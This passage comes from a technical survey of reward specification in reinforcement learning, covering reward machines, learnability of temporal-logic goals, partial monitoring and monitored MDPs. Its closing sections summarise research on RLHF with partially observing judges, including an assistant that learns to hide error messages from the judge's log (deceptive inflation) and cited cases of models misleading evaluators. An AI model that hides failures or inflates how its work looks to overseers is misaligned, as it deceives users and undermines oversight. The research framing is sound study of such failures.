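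Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth axiom. Mopping the hall is better than vacuuming it if the robot has vacuumed the kitchen, but worse if the robot has mopped the kitchen, so the first step reverses the preference.

A designer can also use several rewards at once, an approach that *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) studies. In the two-room task, one reward could count vacuumed rooms and another mopped rooms, and the owner could require a minimum of each. Several rewards can express strictly more tasks than one, but Bowling and colleagues point out that the extra tasks break at least one of the axioms.

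Another of Abel and colleagues' examples is less convincing. In it, the only acceptable policy takes a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches, and no reward can favour it over a policy that differs only in that state. Bowling and colleagues object that both policies produce the same histories, so there is no reason for a goal to distinguish them. They also object to defining goals by policies, because this leaves an agent with little to do except carry out the policy it is given. Their criticism works well against this example but not against the two-room task, because the owner can describe what she wants entirely in terms of what happens in the rooms.

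Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. For each policy, it computes how often the agent can expect to visit each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of the unknown rewards weighted by these visit counts, so each requirement on values becomes a linear equation or inequality. Linear programming solves these or shows that they conflict. The algorithm only compares the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single action, and it runs in polynomial time.

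To see how common inexpressible tasks are, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks were inexpressible, and the share rose when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. People don't choose tasks at random, so these results don't show how often designers will run into the problem. They also proved that even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who isn't sure which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward.

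### Limits and risk

Constraints cause a different kind of trouble. Suppose the owner wants as many clean floors as possible, but will accept at most 0.5 expected breakages a night. The robot has three plans:

| Plan | Clean floors | Breakages |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 1 |
| Careful | 1 | 0 |
| Stay docked | 0 | 0 |

The fast plan exceeds the limit, so the owner prefers the careful one. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot runs. The fast plan then gives 1 clean floor and 0.5 breakages on average, which is within the limit, while the careful plan gives 0.5 clean floors, so the owner now prefers the fast plan. This reversal violates independence, so no reward can reproduce her preferences. Bowling and colleagues make the same point with an abstract example.

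An absolute ban violates continuity instead. An owner who accepts no chance of a breakage will prefer a mediocre night without breakages to any lottery between a perfect night and a broken vase, however small the chance of the broken vase. So no such lottery is exactly as good as the mediocre night.

A defender of the reward hypothesis can say the owner should replace her limit with a penalty for each breakage. If the penalty equals the value of 1.5 clean floors, the fast plan is worth 0.5 and the careful plan 1, and a coin flip halves both, so her preferences stay consistent. But a robot that maximizes this reward may exceed her original limit whenever doing so yields enough extra clean floors. An owner whose limit comes from a law or a contract won't accept that. The theorem doesn't determine whether to revise her preferences or the axioms.

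Goals that penalize risk can also be hard to write as rewards. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether its second reward is 0 or 1. Suppose the designer scores a policy by its average total reward minus $c$ times the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, with no variance. This second policy scores higher when $c$ is greater than 2, but it requires the agent to remember the first reward. An agent that maximizes the expected sum of a Markov reward never needs to remember anything outside the current state, so no Markov reward leads to this policy unless the state includes the first reward.

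Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to their fifth axiom and fix it by adding the earlier reward to the state. This makes the right policy optimal in their example. But a variance penalty can also violate the independence axiom, and adding memory doesn't fix that. With $c = 3$, a certain total of 2 scores higher than a certain total of 1. If a coin flip replaces each total with 0 half the time, the scores become −2 and −0.25, which reverses the order.

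### Reward machines

A designer who gives up Markov rewards can state a goal in several other ways, but each has goals it can't express. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares them by which rankings of policies each can produce. For example, the long-run average reward per step ignores anything that happens only once. If one robot breaks a vase on its first night and then works exactly like another that broke nothing, both have the same average. A Markov reward or a temporal-logic formula can distinguish them. But a formula can't give three deterministic policies three different ranks in a deterministic environment, because each policy produces a single history and the formula is either true or false of it. Temporal logic can still express the two-room task, as can a reward machine.

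A *reward machine* is a finite automaton that reads true-or-false labels of events and gives out rewards. Its current state records whatever the reward needs to know about the past. Suppose a robot has to fetch a key and then open a door. The machine starts in the state "no key" and follows these rules:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no key | at the key | has key | 0 |
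| no key | at the door | no key | 0 |
| has key | at the door | finished | 1 |

For any other event, the machine stays where it is and the reward is 0.

Suppose the robot moves along a corridor of five squares, starting on square 3, with the key on square 1 and the door on square 5. If the robot observes only its square, a deterministic policy always takes the same action on square 3. If that action is to go right, the robot never fetches the key, and if it is to go left, the robot never gets back past square 3 to the door. If the robot also observes the machine's state, it can go left until it has the key and then go right. It reaches the key in two steps and the door in four more. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward at the sixth step is worth $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$.

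The reward is Markov again if each state is a pair of a square and a machine state, so value iteration and ordinary learning algorithms work. This makes the problem larger, with ten pairs instead of five squares in this example, not counting the finished state.

A reward machine also makes it easy to encourage progress without creating a new loophole. If the designer gives a reward of 0.1 for every step on the key's square and 1 for reaching the door, a robot on the key's square can collect a discounted total of 1.0 by staying there forever. Walking to the door is worth only 0.73, so the robot stays. A reward machine can give the 0.1 just once, when its state changes from "no key" to "has key".

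The designer still has to choose these numbers. In *RLAF*, Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025) use an automaton only to rank histories, then learn a reward function that agrees with the rankings. One of their scoring rules multiplies the number of completed subtasks by a large weight and subtracts a small penalty for the distance to the next subtask. With weights of 10 and 1, a robot that has the key and stands two squares from the door scores 8, while a robot that stands next to the key but doesn't have it yet scores −1. Only the order of the scores matters, so the weights need little tuning. The paper reports that this method often did better than reward machines and methods based on temporal logic.

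### Counting, arithmetic and learned memory

A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can't count without limit. It can express "collect three keys, then open three doors", but not "collect some number of keys, then open the same number of doors". Reward machines can express only *regular* languages, the sets of sequences that a finite automaton can recognize.

Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, remove this limit by writing rewards in a language that engineers use to check programs as they run. Its rules can store numbers, compare them and count down. In the keys and doors example, a rule would add one to a counter at each key and subtract one at each door. The same rule works for any number of keys, whereas a reward machine needs at least one state for each number.

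In one of their tests, an agent on a grid had to visit the letter A, which gave it a number $N$, then B, then C, and then D exactly $N$ times. Their agent learned the task for every $N$ from 1 to 10. The rival method, an automaton with counters, failed for $N$ above 3 because they had defined its inputs only up to 3, a choice they call arbitrary. For $N$ up to 3, one version of the rival learned faster than their agent. The test does show that the designer has to list every possible number in advance for the rival but not for the new language.

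Another of their tests shows why the agent should observe the machine's state. They set $N$ to 1 and compared their method with an older system that uses the same language but hides the monitor's state from the agent. Stepping onto C is correct after B but a failure before B, so an agent that can't observe the state gets different rewards for the same move. The older system didn't learn the task reliably. The new language also has a drawback. If the stored numbers can grow without limit, the agent faces infinitely many states, and the usual guarantee that table-based learning converges no longer applies.

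Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, extend the basic statements instead of the memory. In ordinary temporal logic, "the robot is at the box" is a true-or-false symbol, and somebody has to write a program that computes it. In their language, the designer writes a formula about the state itself. For example, a warehouse robot is at the right box if

$$(x - x_o)^2 + (y - y_o)^2 < r^2 \;\wedge\; i = \text{“H123”} \;\wedge\; \text{weight} < 10$$

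where $(x, y)$ is the robot's position, $(x_o, y_o)$ is the box's position and $i$ is the box's identification number. A general-purpose solver evaluates the formula at each step, so a new task needs only a new formula. (The solver needs the coordinates and weight as numbers, and getting them from a camera is a separate problem.)

With the full language, a computer can't always determine whether some sequence of events satisfies a formula. Olivieri and colleagues therefore remove the operators that compare a quantity now with the same quantity at the next step. A computer can always decide whether a formula in the restricted language is satisfiable, as long as the underlying theory, such as arithmetic on real numbers, is decidable. It can then translate each formula into an automaton, which works as a reward machine.

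Rewards of this kind are rare, because the robot gets nothing until it completes the task. Olivieri and colleagues combine two techniques for learning more from each attempt. The first relies on the robot running the automaton itself, which lets it work out what each step would have earned in each of the automaton's other states. In the corridor, a robot that reaches the door without the key can learn that the same step would have earned 1 with the key. The second, hindsight experience replay, treats the state where a failed attempt ended as if it had been the goal. The researchers tested the combination on four car-parking tasks, with 20 runs each. It was the best method or close to it on every task, and the only one that learned the hardest task.

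*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* uses no automaton. One network predicts, from the history so far, the probability that the agent will satisfy the specification. A second network chooses actions based on the current state and the features the first network has learned. If the predictions are good, these features must contain whatever matters about the past.

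The researchers tested this on a grid where the agent had to make some number of trips of one kind and then the same number of another. Four of five runs reached nine trips of each kind, but the fifth got stuck at one. A rival method that used an automaton reached two, even though its automaton had 137 states and could count to 15. When a simulated four-legged robot did tasks that an automaton can represent, a simple classifier could recover the automaton's state from the predictor's internal activity with over 99% accuracy.

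A proof shows that the features are enough for an optimal policy, but it assumes that different automaton states lead to clearly different probabilities of success. This assumption fails early in training if the agent never succeeds. In the corridor, a robot that never reaches the door has zero chance of success with or without the key, so the predictor can predict success without keeping track of the key. The proof also shows only that a good policy exists, and training may not find it, as happened in the run that got stuck at one trip.

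### Exact goals that an agent can't reliably learn

Even when a goal is exact and the agent can observe everything the goal refers to, there may be no algorithm that guarantees a good policy after a number of trials the designer can set in advance. Goals about an unlimited future have this problem.

Suppose the cleaning robot must repeatedly cross a landing without ever falling down the stairs. It can pass the stairwell on the left or the right. One side is completely safe, and the other carries a one-in-a-million chance of falling at each crossing. The dangerous side is the left in half of all houses and the right in the rest, and the robot isn't told which kind of house it is in. If it falls during training, somebody puts it back.

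In 10,000 practice crossings, the robot goes the dangerous way at most 10,000 times, so the chance that it never falls is at least

$$(1 - 0.000001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99$$

In that case, the two kinds of house look the same to the robot, so it has to guess. It never falls if it guesses right, but if it guesses wrong and keeps going that way, it eventually falls with probability 1. Switching between the two ways forever doesn't help, since it still goes the dangerous way infinitely often. The robot therefore ends up with the worst possible policy in nearly half of all cases.

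More practice helps against this particular danger, but a smaller one would defeat it again. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use a similar pair of environments. If the hidden transition has probability $p$ and the designer accepts a failure probability of at most $\delta$, the number of samples must be at least

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

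For $\delta = 0.1$, this number is about 1.6 million when $p$ is one in a million and about 1.6 billion when $p$ is one in a billion. PAC-learnability requires a bound on this number that holds without knowing $p$, but no such bound exists because the number grows without limit as $p$ shrinks.

Yang and colleagues prove that this happens with every formula of linear temporal logic except the *finitary* ones, whose truth or falsity is always settled within a fixed number of steps. A formula is therefore PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. For every other formula, there is an infinite sequence of events in which no finite number of steps settles whether the formula is true. For example, a robot that has crossed the landing safely for years may still fall tomorrow, and one that has never reached its goal may still get there. From any such sequence, one can build a pair of environments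 like the two kinds of house. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contains a weaker version of the theorem, found independently at about the same time.

Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms for temporal logic in environments with hidden transitions of different probabilities, down to one in a thousand. The algorithms needed many more samples when the probability was lower, as the theorem predicts.

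Finitary goals are learnable because a small danger matters little over a fixed period. If the robot only has to avoid falling in its next 1,000 crossings, the wrong choice gives it a 0.1% chance of failure, which most designers would tolerate. Having a clean floor at the end of a fixed-length shift is also a finitary goal, so the robot could learn to achieve it if it could observe the floor.

Discounted rewards are learnable for much the same reason. Suppose a fall costs 1 point and the discount factor is 0.99 per crossing. Always going the dangerous way then costs about

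$$\frac{0.000001}{1 - 0.99} = 0.0001$$

points, so a robot that can't tell which way is dangerous loses almost nothing. After 1,000 crossings, whatever happens counts at most $0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$ times as much as it would have at the start, so a learner can ignore it.

The same argument works for any objective that is *continuous*, meaning that for every error $\varepsilon$, there is a number $H$ such that the first $H$ steps determine the objective's value to within $\varepsilon$. If a program can compute $H$ and approximate the value from those steps, a learner can treat the objective as one with a fixed horizon. "Never fall" isn't continuous, because however many safe crossings the robot has made, its score can still drop from 1 to 0.

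### Changing the objective or the assumptions

Most recent methods avoid the limit by changing the goal. Olivieri and colleagues use finite sequences and count an attempt as a success only if the agent finishes within a time limit. In the experiments with the four-legged robot, the formulas included goals such as "visit the blue landmark again and again", but the scores covered only 675 or 750 steps. Alinejad and colleagues use discounting, and they prove that their method finds a nearly optimal policy if, among other things, the agent explores enough. For the robot in the house with the stairs, exploring enough requires falling at least once.

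Yang and colleagues note that some researchers replace "always" and "eventually" with softer versions that approach the originals as a parameter approaches its limit. Yang and colleagues conjecture that goals written this way are learnable at any fixed setting of the parameter, but that the original formula, at the limit, is not. They also describe algorithms with weaker guarantees. One from 2019 returns a policy and an estimate of how far that policy may be from the best, but the estimate can be 1, which gives the designer no information.

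Another option is to assume more about the environment. A 2014 algorithm, for example, requires the designer to state the smallest probability of any possible transition. If every possible fall has a probability of at least one in a thousand, then 4,603 crossings without a fall are enough for the robot to treat a way of crossing as safe with high confidence, because a dangerous one would have caused a fall by then with at least 99% probability. If the smallest probability is one in a million, the same test takes about 4.6 million crossings. The robot can't check the assumption from its own experience, because it is unlikely to have seen the rare falls that would refute it.

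Whether changing the goal is acceptable depends on how many robots there are. For a single robot, a danger that lowers the score by 0.0001 points hardly matters. But a manufacturer with a million robots in identical houses, each crossing the landing once a night, can expect about one fall every two nights if half of them go the dangerous way. There is then a 99% chance that at least one robot will fall within ten nights, and if the robots share their records, the others can learn from the fall which way to go.

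## Learning when success is not observed

A robot that falls down the stairs can learn to avoid them, but practice doesn't help when a failure doesn't affect what the agent observes. Suppose the cleaning robot can mop with pine or lemon detergent. They clean equally well, but one wears away the varnish, which loses the owner 1 point a night, and the other is harmless. The robot can sense dirt but not varnish, so it observes the same things whichever detergent it uses.

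Either pine does the damage or lemon does. Let $N$ be the expected number of nights, out of $T$, on which a learning algorithm uses pine. The robot's observations are the same in both cases, so $N$ is the same in both, even if the algorithm randomizes. Using the harmless detergent every night would incur no loss, so the expected regret is $N$ if pine does the damage and $T - N$ if lemon does. These add up to $T$, so at least one of them is at least $T/2$, and no algorithm can guarantee less than that. Flipping a coin every night gives exactly $T/2$ in both cases.

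The goal in this example is exact, and the designer could store it in the robot's memory. But like the printer scheduler that couldn't detect bugs, the robot lacks information, and a faster computer or a longer trial won't provide it.

### How much feedback is enough

In *Partial monitoring*, Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013) study a general version of this problem. In each round, the learner picks an action $a$ and the environment produces an outcome $x$, which the learner doesn't observe. The learner knows one table that gives the loss $L(a, x)$ and another that gives the feedback $\Phi(a, x)$, but each round it receives only the feedback.

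The tables can be related in any way. If the feedback is the loss itself, the game is a *bandit* problem, as with the robot with two routes whose owner reports each morning on the route it used. If the feedback lists the loss that every action would have produced, the learner has full information. *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (2019) treats both as special cases.

To choose well, the learner has to estimate differences in loss between actions. A game is *globally observable* if it can always do this from some combination of feedback. In the definition that *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) uses, there must be a "witness function" $w$ for every pair of actions $a$ and $b$, such that for every outcome $x$

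$$\sum_{c} w(c, \Phi(c, x)) = L(a, x) - L(b, x)$$

The sum runs over all actions $c$, so the learner may need to take a bad action to find out which of two good ones is better. The detergent game has no witness function. Its feedback never changes, so the left-hand side is the same whichever detergent does the damage, while the right-hand side is 1 in one case and −1 in the other.

*Local observability* is a stricter condition. Two actions are neighbours if the best choice can switch directly from one to the other as the outcome probabilities shift. In a locally observable game, the learner can compare any two neighbours using only the feedback from those two, with a small adjustment for games with redundant actions.

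Bartók and colleagues classified nearly all games with finitely many actions and outcomes by the regret that the best algorithm can guarantee, and *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the proof. Leaving out constants and logarithms, there are four classes:

| Class | Condition | Regret after $T$ rounds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | no two actions are neighbours | 0 | two equally good brushes, one of which always uses more power |
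| Easy | locally observable | $\sqrt{T}$ | tasting apples before selling them |
| Hard | globally but not locally observable | $T^{2/3}$ | detergents, with an expensive varnish test |
| Hopeless | not globally observable | $T$ | detergents, with no test |

For a million rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000.

*Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) studies a version of the easy game in the table. A grower can sell each apple or bite into it. The grower loses 1 point for selling a rotten apple or for biting into a good one, which nobody will then buy. Only a bite reveals whether the apple was rotten. If about half the apples are rotten, biting loses hardly more points on average than selling, so the grower can gather information with little extra loss. If very few are rotten, biting loses many more points than selling, but the grower needs only a few bites to learn that rotten apples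 are rare.

The varnish test is different. Suppose the detergent that does the damage now varies with the weather, and one of them is harmless more often. On any night, the robot can run a test that reveals which detergent would have done the damage, but it can't clean that night, which costs 1 point. After $n$ tests, its estimate of how often each detergent is harmful is off by roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$. If it picks the wrong one as a result, it loses about that much on every remaining night, so the total loss is around

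$$n + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For a million nights, the loss is about 33,000 with 1,000 tests, 20,000 with 10,000 tests and 103,000 with 100,000 tests. The best number of tests and the resulting loss both grow as $T^{2/3}$.

The number of points the robot loses by testing can change the game's class. If a test lost it only 0.3 points, the game would be easy. When the detergents are almost equally harmful, the robot loses about 0.5 points a night with either one, so testing would bring the smallest loss exactly when the robot needs information.

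A shop that sets a price for each customer also plays a hard game, because it sees whether the customer bought but not how much more they would have paid. But the classes describe the worst case, and *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) shows that the shop's regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$ under some extra assumptions.

Later work finds the same pattern in larger problems. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) derives lower bounds with the same three growth rates for a linear version of the game. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* covers only globally observable games, on the grounds that trivial and hopeless ones are "not interesting from an algorithm design perspective". That is fair, but a designer still needs to know when a game is hopeless, because then the feedback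 needs improving. In the robot example, the owner could add a varnish sensor or inspect the floor.

### Rewards that an agent has to go and measure

In partial monitoring, an action has no effect on later rounds. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, studies agents whose actions have lasting effects. In one of her examples, Alice, who lives in Dominica, gives money to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa. Alice cares about the result but usually doesn't see it.

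Kosoy starts with a problem similar to the detergent problem. An agent begins in a state worth 0.5. One of its two actions always leads to a state worth 1, and the other always leads to a state worth 0. The agent doesn't know which action is which, and its observation never changes.

This problem shows a limit of translating a goal on states into a goal on histories, as the function $u(h)$ did for the cleaning robot. If both possibilities are equally likely, the expected reward given the history is 0.5 at every step, whatever the agent does. With a discount factor of 0.9, every policy is therefore worth 5 points. The agent has no regret under the translated goal, because no policy does better. But an agent that knew the right action would earn $0.5 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \ldots = 9.5$ points. The translated goal gives each policy its correct expected value but does not show the 4.5 points that the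 agent loses through ignorance. A designer who wants to measure that loss needs the original goal on states.

Kosoy traces the problem to giving different rewards to states that no observation can distinguish. She therefore assigns rewards to *instrumental states*. An instrumental state consists of the probabilities of everything the agent would observe under each possible policy, so two states with the same probabilities count as one. The reward function must be continuous. It must also give a mixture of two states the weighted average of their rewards, because no experiment can distinguish the mixture from a lottery between the two states.

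She proves that these reward functions are exactly the ones an experiment can measure. An experiment is a policy that is certain to end, together with a score for the history it produces. For every such reward function, there is an experiment whose expected score equals the reward of the state where the experiment began.

An experiment to check for success may use up resources or destroy the result. Kosoy imagines a machine that makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers. It can open a shutter to look in, but opening the shutter sets off the equipment and ruins the paperclips. To have any paperclips, it must keep the shutter closed most of the time and rely on what it learned from the few times it looked.

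Her learning guarantee covers a simpler case, in which the agent observes the state but doesn't know what the state is worth. For example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold but doesn't know whether gold is heavier until it runs an experiment. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It draws one hypothesis about the environment at random, according to its current beliefs.
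2. It follows the policy that would be best if the hypothesis were true, for a random number of steps.
3. It runs the experiment that estimates the reward.

With discount factor $\gamma$, the average regret per step shrinks at least as fast as

$$\sqrt[3]{(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}$$

as $\gamma$ approaches 1, up to a constant factor. An agent with discount factor $\gamma$ effectively plans about $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. Over $H$ steps, the total regret is then about $H^{2/3}$, apart from a logarithm, which is the same rate as in the hard games. When the agent perceives its reward directly, the corresponding bound has a square root in place of the cube root. The guarantee also assumes that the experiment's expected duration is bounded and that the agent can recover from any mistake.

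One kind of goal doesn't fit this approach. Suppose a bodyguard robot can save its client only by blocking a bullet, which would destroy the robot. If a destroyed robot receives the same blank observation whether the client lives or dies, the two results are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. Yet it seems reasonable to want a bodyguard that makes the sacrifice. Kosoy can allow such goals by giving up the learning guarantee. She also suggests letting the robot consult an adviser who knows when the sacrifice is right. She thinks a guarantee is plausible in that case but leaves the proof to future work.

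### Supervisors who come and go

Often an agent can observe its reward only some of the time. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who scores an agent's work and then leaves. The agent no longer receives scores, but its task hasn't changed, because the supervisor would still give the same scores if present.

A *Markov decision process* is the usual model of states, actions, transition probabilities and Markov rewards. A *monitored Markov decision process* adds a monitor, which has its own states and actions and may subtract from the agent's reward when used. At each step, the environment generates a reward, and the monitor shows the agent either a number or the symbol $\bot$, for "unobservable". Rewards count towards the agent's total whether or not the monitor shows them. If a programmer recorded $\bot$ as zero, a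 cleaning robot whose supervisor acts as the monitor would learn that cleaning is worthless whenever the supervisor is out.

*Beyond Optimism* (2024) shows that optimism, a standard way of exploring, fails here. Optimistic algorithms treat anything untested as if it gave the highest possible reward. This usually works, because a disappointing result lowers the estimate and the agent moves on to something else. In the paper's example, an agent can collect a small coin nearby or a large one further away, but it observes a coin's value only if it has pressed a button, which reduces its reward. If it hasn't pressed the button, the agent learns nothing from collecting the small coin, so its estimate for that coin stays at the maximum. The large coin's estimate is no higher, and the small coin is closer, so the agent collects the small coin every time.

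More feedback on the other squares doesn't necessarily help. In another version, the agent observes at every step a penalty that grows with its distance from the large coin. It still prefers the small coin, because collecting it ends the penalties sooner. To learn the best policy, the agent has to press the button first, although pressing it is never part of that policy. The button has the same role as the varnish test.

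If the monitor never shows any rewards, the agent cannot solve the problem. If it shows only some of them, a cautious agent can assume that every reward it can never observe is as low as possible. This gives the best worst-case guarantee, but a cleaning robot that did this might avoid every room its owner never inspects.

The agent can also generalize. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) studies agents that use function approximation to apply what they learn in one state to similar states. A robot whose owner inspects only the kitchen could then predict that a clean hall is worth as much as a clean kitchen. It would probably be right, but if vacuuming ruined an antique carpet in the hall, the robot would never observe the damage. The paper therefore also explores robust methods for choosing a policy when the agent is uncertain.

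### Judges who see only part of the work

In the examples so far, the agent receives either a true score or none. But people who judge an AI system's work usually rate what they can see and fill in the rest with what they believe. They rarely say that they couldn't observe whether it succeeded.

These ratings matter because of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of behaviours, and an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices and trains the model to maximize it. Write $G(s)$ for the *return*, the total discounted reward of a course of events $s$. A standard assumption is that a judge who sees everything prefers $s$ to $s'$ with probability

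$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (G(s) - G(s'))}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how consistently the judge picks the better one. With $\beta = 1$, for example, a difference of 1 point gives a probability of 73%. The formula also works backwards, so enough comparisons reveal all the differences in return, and these determine the best policy.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, ask what happens when the judge sees only observations $o = O(s)$. The judge then has a belief $B(s' \mid o)$ about what really happened and compares expected returns under that belief. If the algorithm takes for granted that the judge saw everything, it learns the wrong function:

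$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software while the judge reads a log, and the assistant can add a command that hides error messages. In a version with made-up numbers, an installation succeeds with probability 0.6. Success is worth 1, a failure with an error message is worth −1, and a hidden failure is worth −1.5, because the user finds out later. Not trying is worth 0. When the log doesn't mention the program, the judge thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant didn't try, so she values that log at −0.15.

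| Policy | True average return | Average return according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Don't try | 0.00 | −0.15 |

RLHF would train this assistant to hide errors. If the judge thought the chance of a hidden failure was above two thirds, RLHF would train it to show them instead. Lang and colleagues tested their own version of this example with a simulated judge, and the learned behaviour switched exactly where their theory predicted.

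The judge's belief causes the problem. The function $u(h)$ gave every policy its true value because the history contained the agent's actions. But the log doesn't contain the command that hides errors, so the right conclusion to draw from an empty log depends on how often the assistant uses that command. A judge who knew how often and reasoned perfectly would rate every policy correctly on average, as Lang and colleagues point out. But training changes that frequency, and the judge can't see the change.

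They define two ways a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy. Let $J$ be a policy's true average return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average return according to the judge. Let $\bar E^+$ be the average amount by which the judge overestimates the return, counting underestimates as zero, and let $\bar E^-$ be the average amount by which it underestimates the return, counting overestimates as zero.

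- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher $\bar E^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the reference policy.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower $\bar E^-$ and a lower $J$ than the reference policy.

Hiding errors is deceptive inflation, which is defined in terms of averages and doesn't require the system to intend anything. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with an installer that prints nothing when it succeeds. If the judge tends to take silence to mean that the assistant skipped the job, the assistant learns to switch on a long, detailed log that the user would rather not have. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

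Their main theorem assumes that each course of events produces one definite sequence of observations. Let $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ be a policy that is optimal according to the judge but not in truth, and let $\pi^*$ be one that is optimal in truth but not according to the judge. Then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$. The reason is that for every policy

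$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^+ - \bar E^-$$

The left-hand side is larger for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ than for $\pi^*$, because $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$. So compared with $\pi^*$, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has either a higher $\bar E^+$, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower $\bar E^-$, which is overjustification.

The theorem does not show how large these errors are in practice, and the software examples are deliberately tiny, but there is some evidence from real judges. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the judges rewarded it because they thought it had grasped the ball. The paper also cites work in which language models misled people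 who had too little time or skill to check answers and programs.

### Working backwards from the judge's beliefs

If the designer knew what the judge believed, the algorithm could credit each rating to what the judge thought had happened. A good rating for the robot hand would then count in favour of grasping the ball, and the hand would learn to grasp it.

Lang and colleagues work out how much this helps. Some changes to the return function leave every rating the same, because they average out to zero under the judge's belief after each observation. No amount of feedback can detect such a change. If $\mathbf{B}$ is the matrix of the judge's beliefs and $\Gamma$ is the matrix that turns rewards for states into returns, the return functions that fit all the feedback are those of the form

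$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad \text{where } G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

and $c$ is a constant. Here $\ker \mathbf{B}$ contains the undetectable changes and $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$ contains the return functions that some reward for states can produce. Lang and colleagues call the overlap the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines the return function up to a constant, and therefore the best policy.

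When the assistant can hide errors, feedback leaves some ambiguity about the return function, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant added the command. Suppose that when the judge sees a success, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant added it. From her ratings, the assistant can then learn only the sum of 0.9 times the value of an ordinary success and 0.1 times the value of a success with the command. This sum is 1 if both values are 1, but also if they are 0.5 and 5.5, and an assistant that learned 0.5 and 5.5 would always add the command. The example with the long log has no ambiguity, so feedback is enough to recover its return function.

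In four small tests with a simulated judge, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given the judge's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because ambiguity remained in that case. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors about the judge's beliefs, which nobody will know exactly, lead to only small errors about the return function.

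A judge is also unlikely to have a probability for every possible course of events, so Lang and Forré assume that people think in terms of *features*, such as whether a story is scary. The value of a story is the sum of its features' strengths, each multiplied by that feature's weight. The judge's rating applies the same weights, but to the strengths she believes the features have.

In their example, a child called Alice rates four stories:

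| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

These are four equations with four unknowns, and the only solution is −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for a non-linear plot, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. The designer can now predict how much Alice would like any other story.

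In general, the feedback determines the return function if the true feature strengths of every course of events are a weighted sum of the strengths the judge believed she saw in the examples. Lang and Forré call a model of the judge *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity. Background knowledge can replace missing examples. For example, if the designer knows that the weights for scariness and moral lessons add up to zero, Alice doesn't need to rate story 3.

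A designer can sometimes learn the right return function even when the judge is wrong about an example. Suppose a programmer rates pieces of code and overlooks a security hole in one of them, which she rates 2. If she doesn't notice a security hole in any of the others either, her ratings contain no information about how bad she thinks security holes are, and a return function that rewards them fits her feedback perfectly. But if she notices one in an otherwise identical piece of code and rates it −8, the weight for a security hole must be −10. The designer, who knows that she overlooked the hole in the first piece, can then work out that its true value is also −8. A false belief therefore does no harm if the designer knows about it and the ratings still determine every weight that matters. Without background knowledge, the ratings may not determine those weights if the judge never believes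 she has seen a certain feature, or if two features always appear in the same proportion in what she believes she has seen. In the second case, her ratings reveal only the combined value of the two features, as with the ordinary successes and the successes with the added command.

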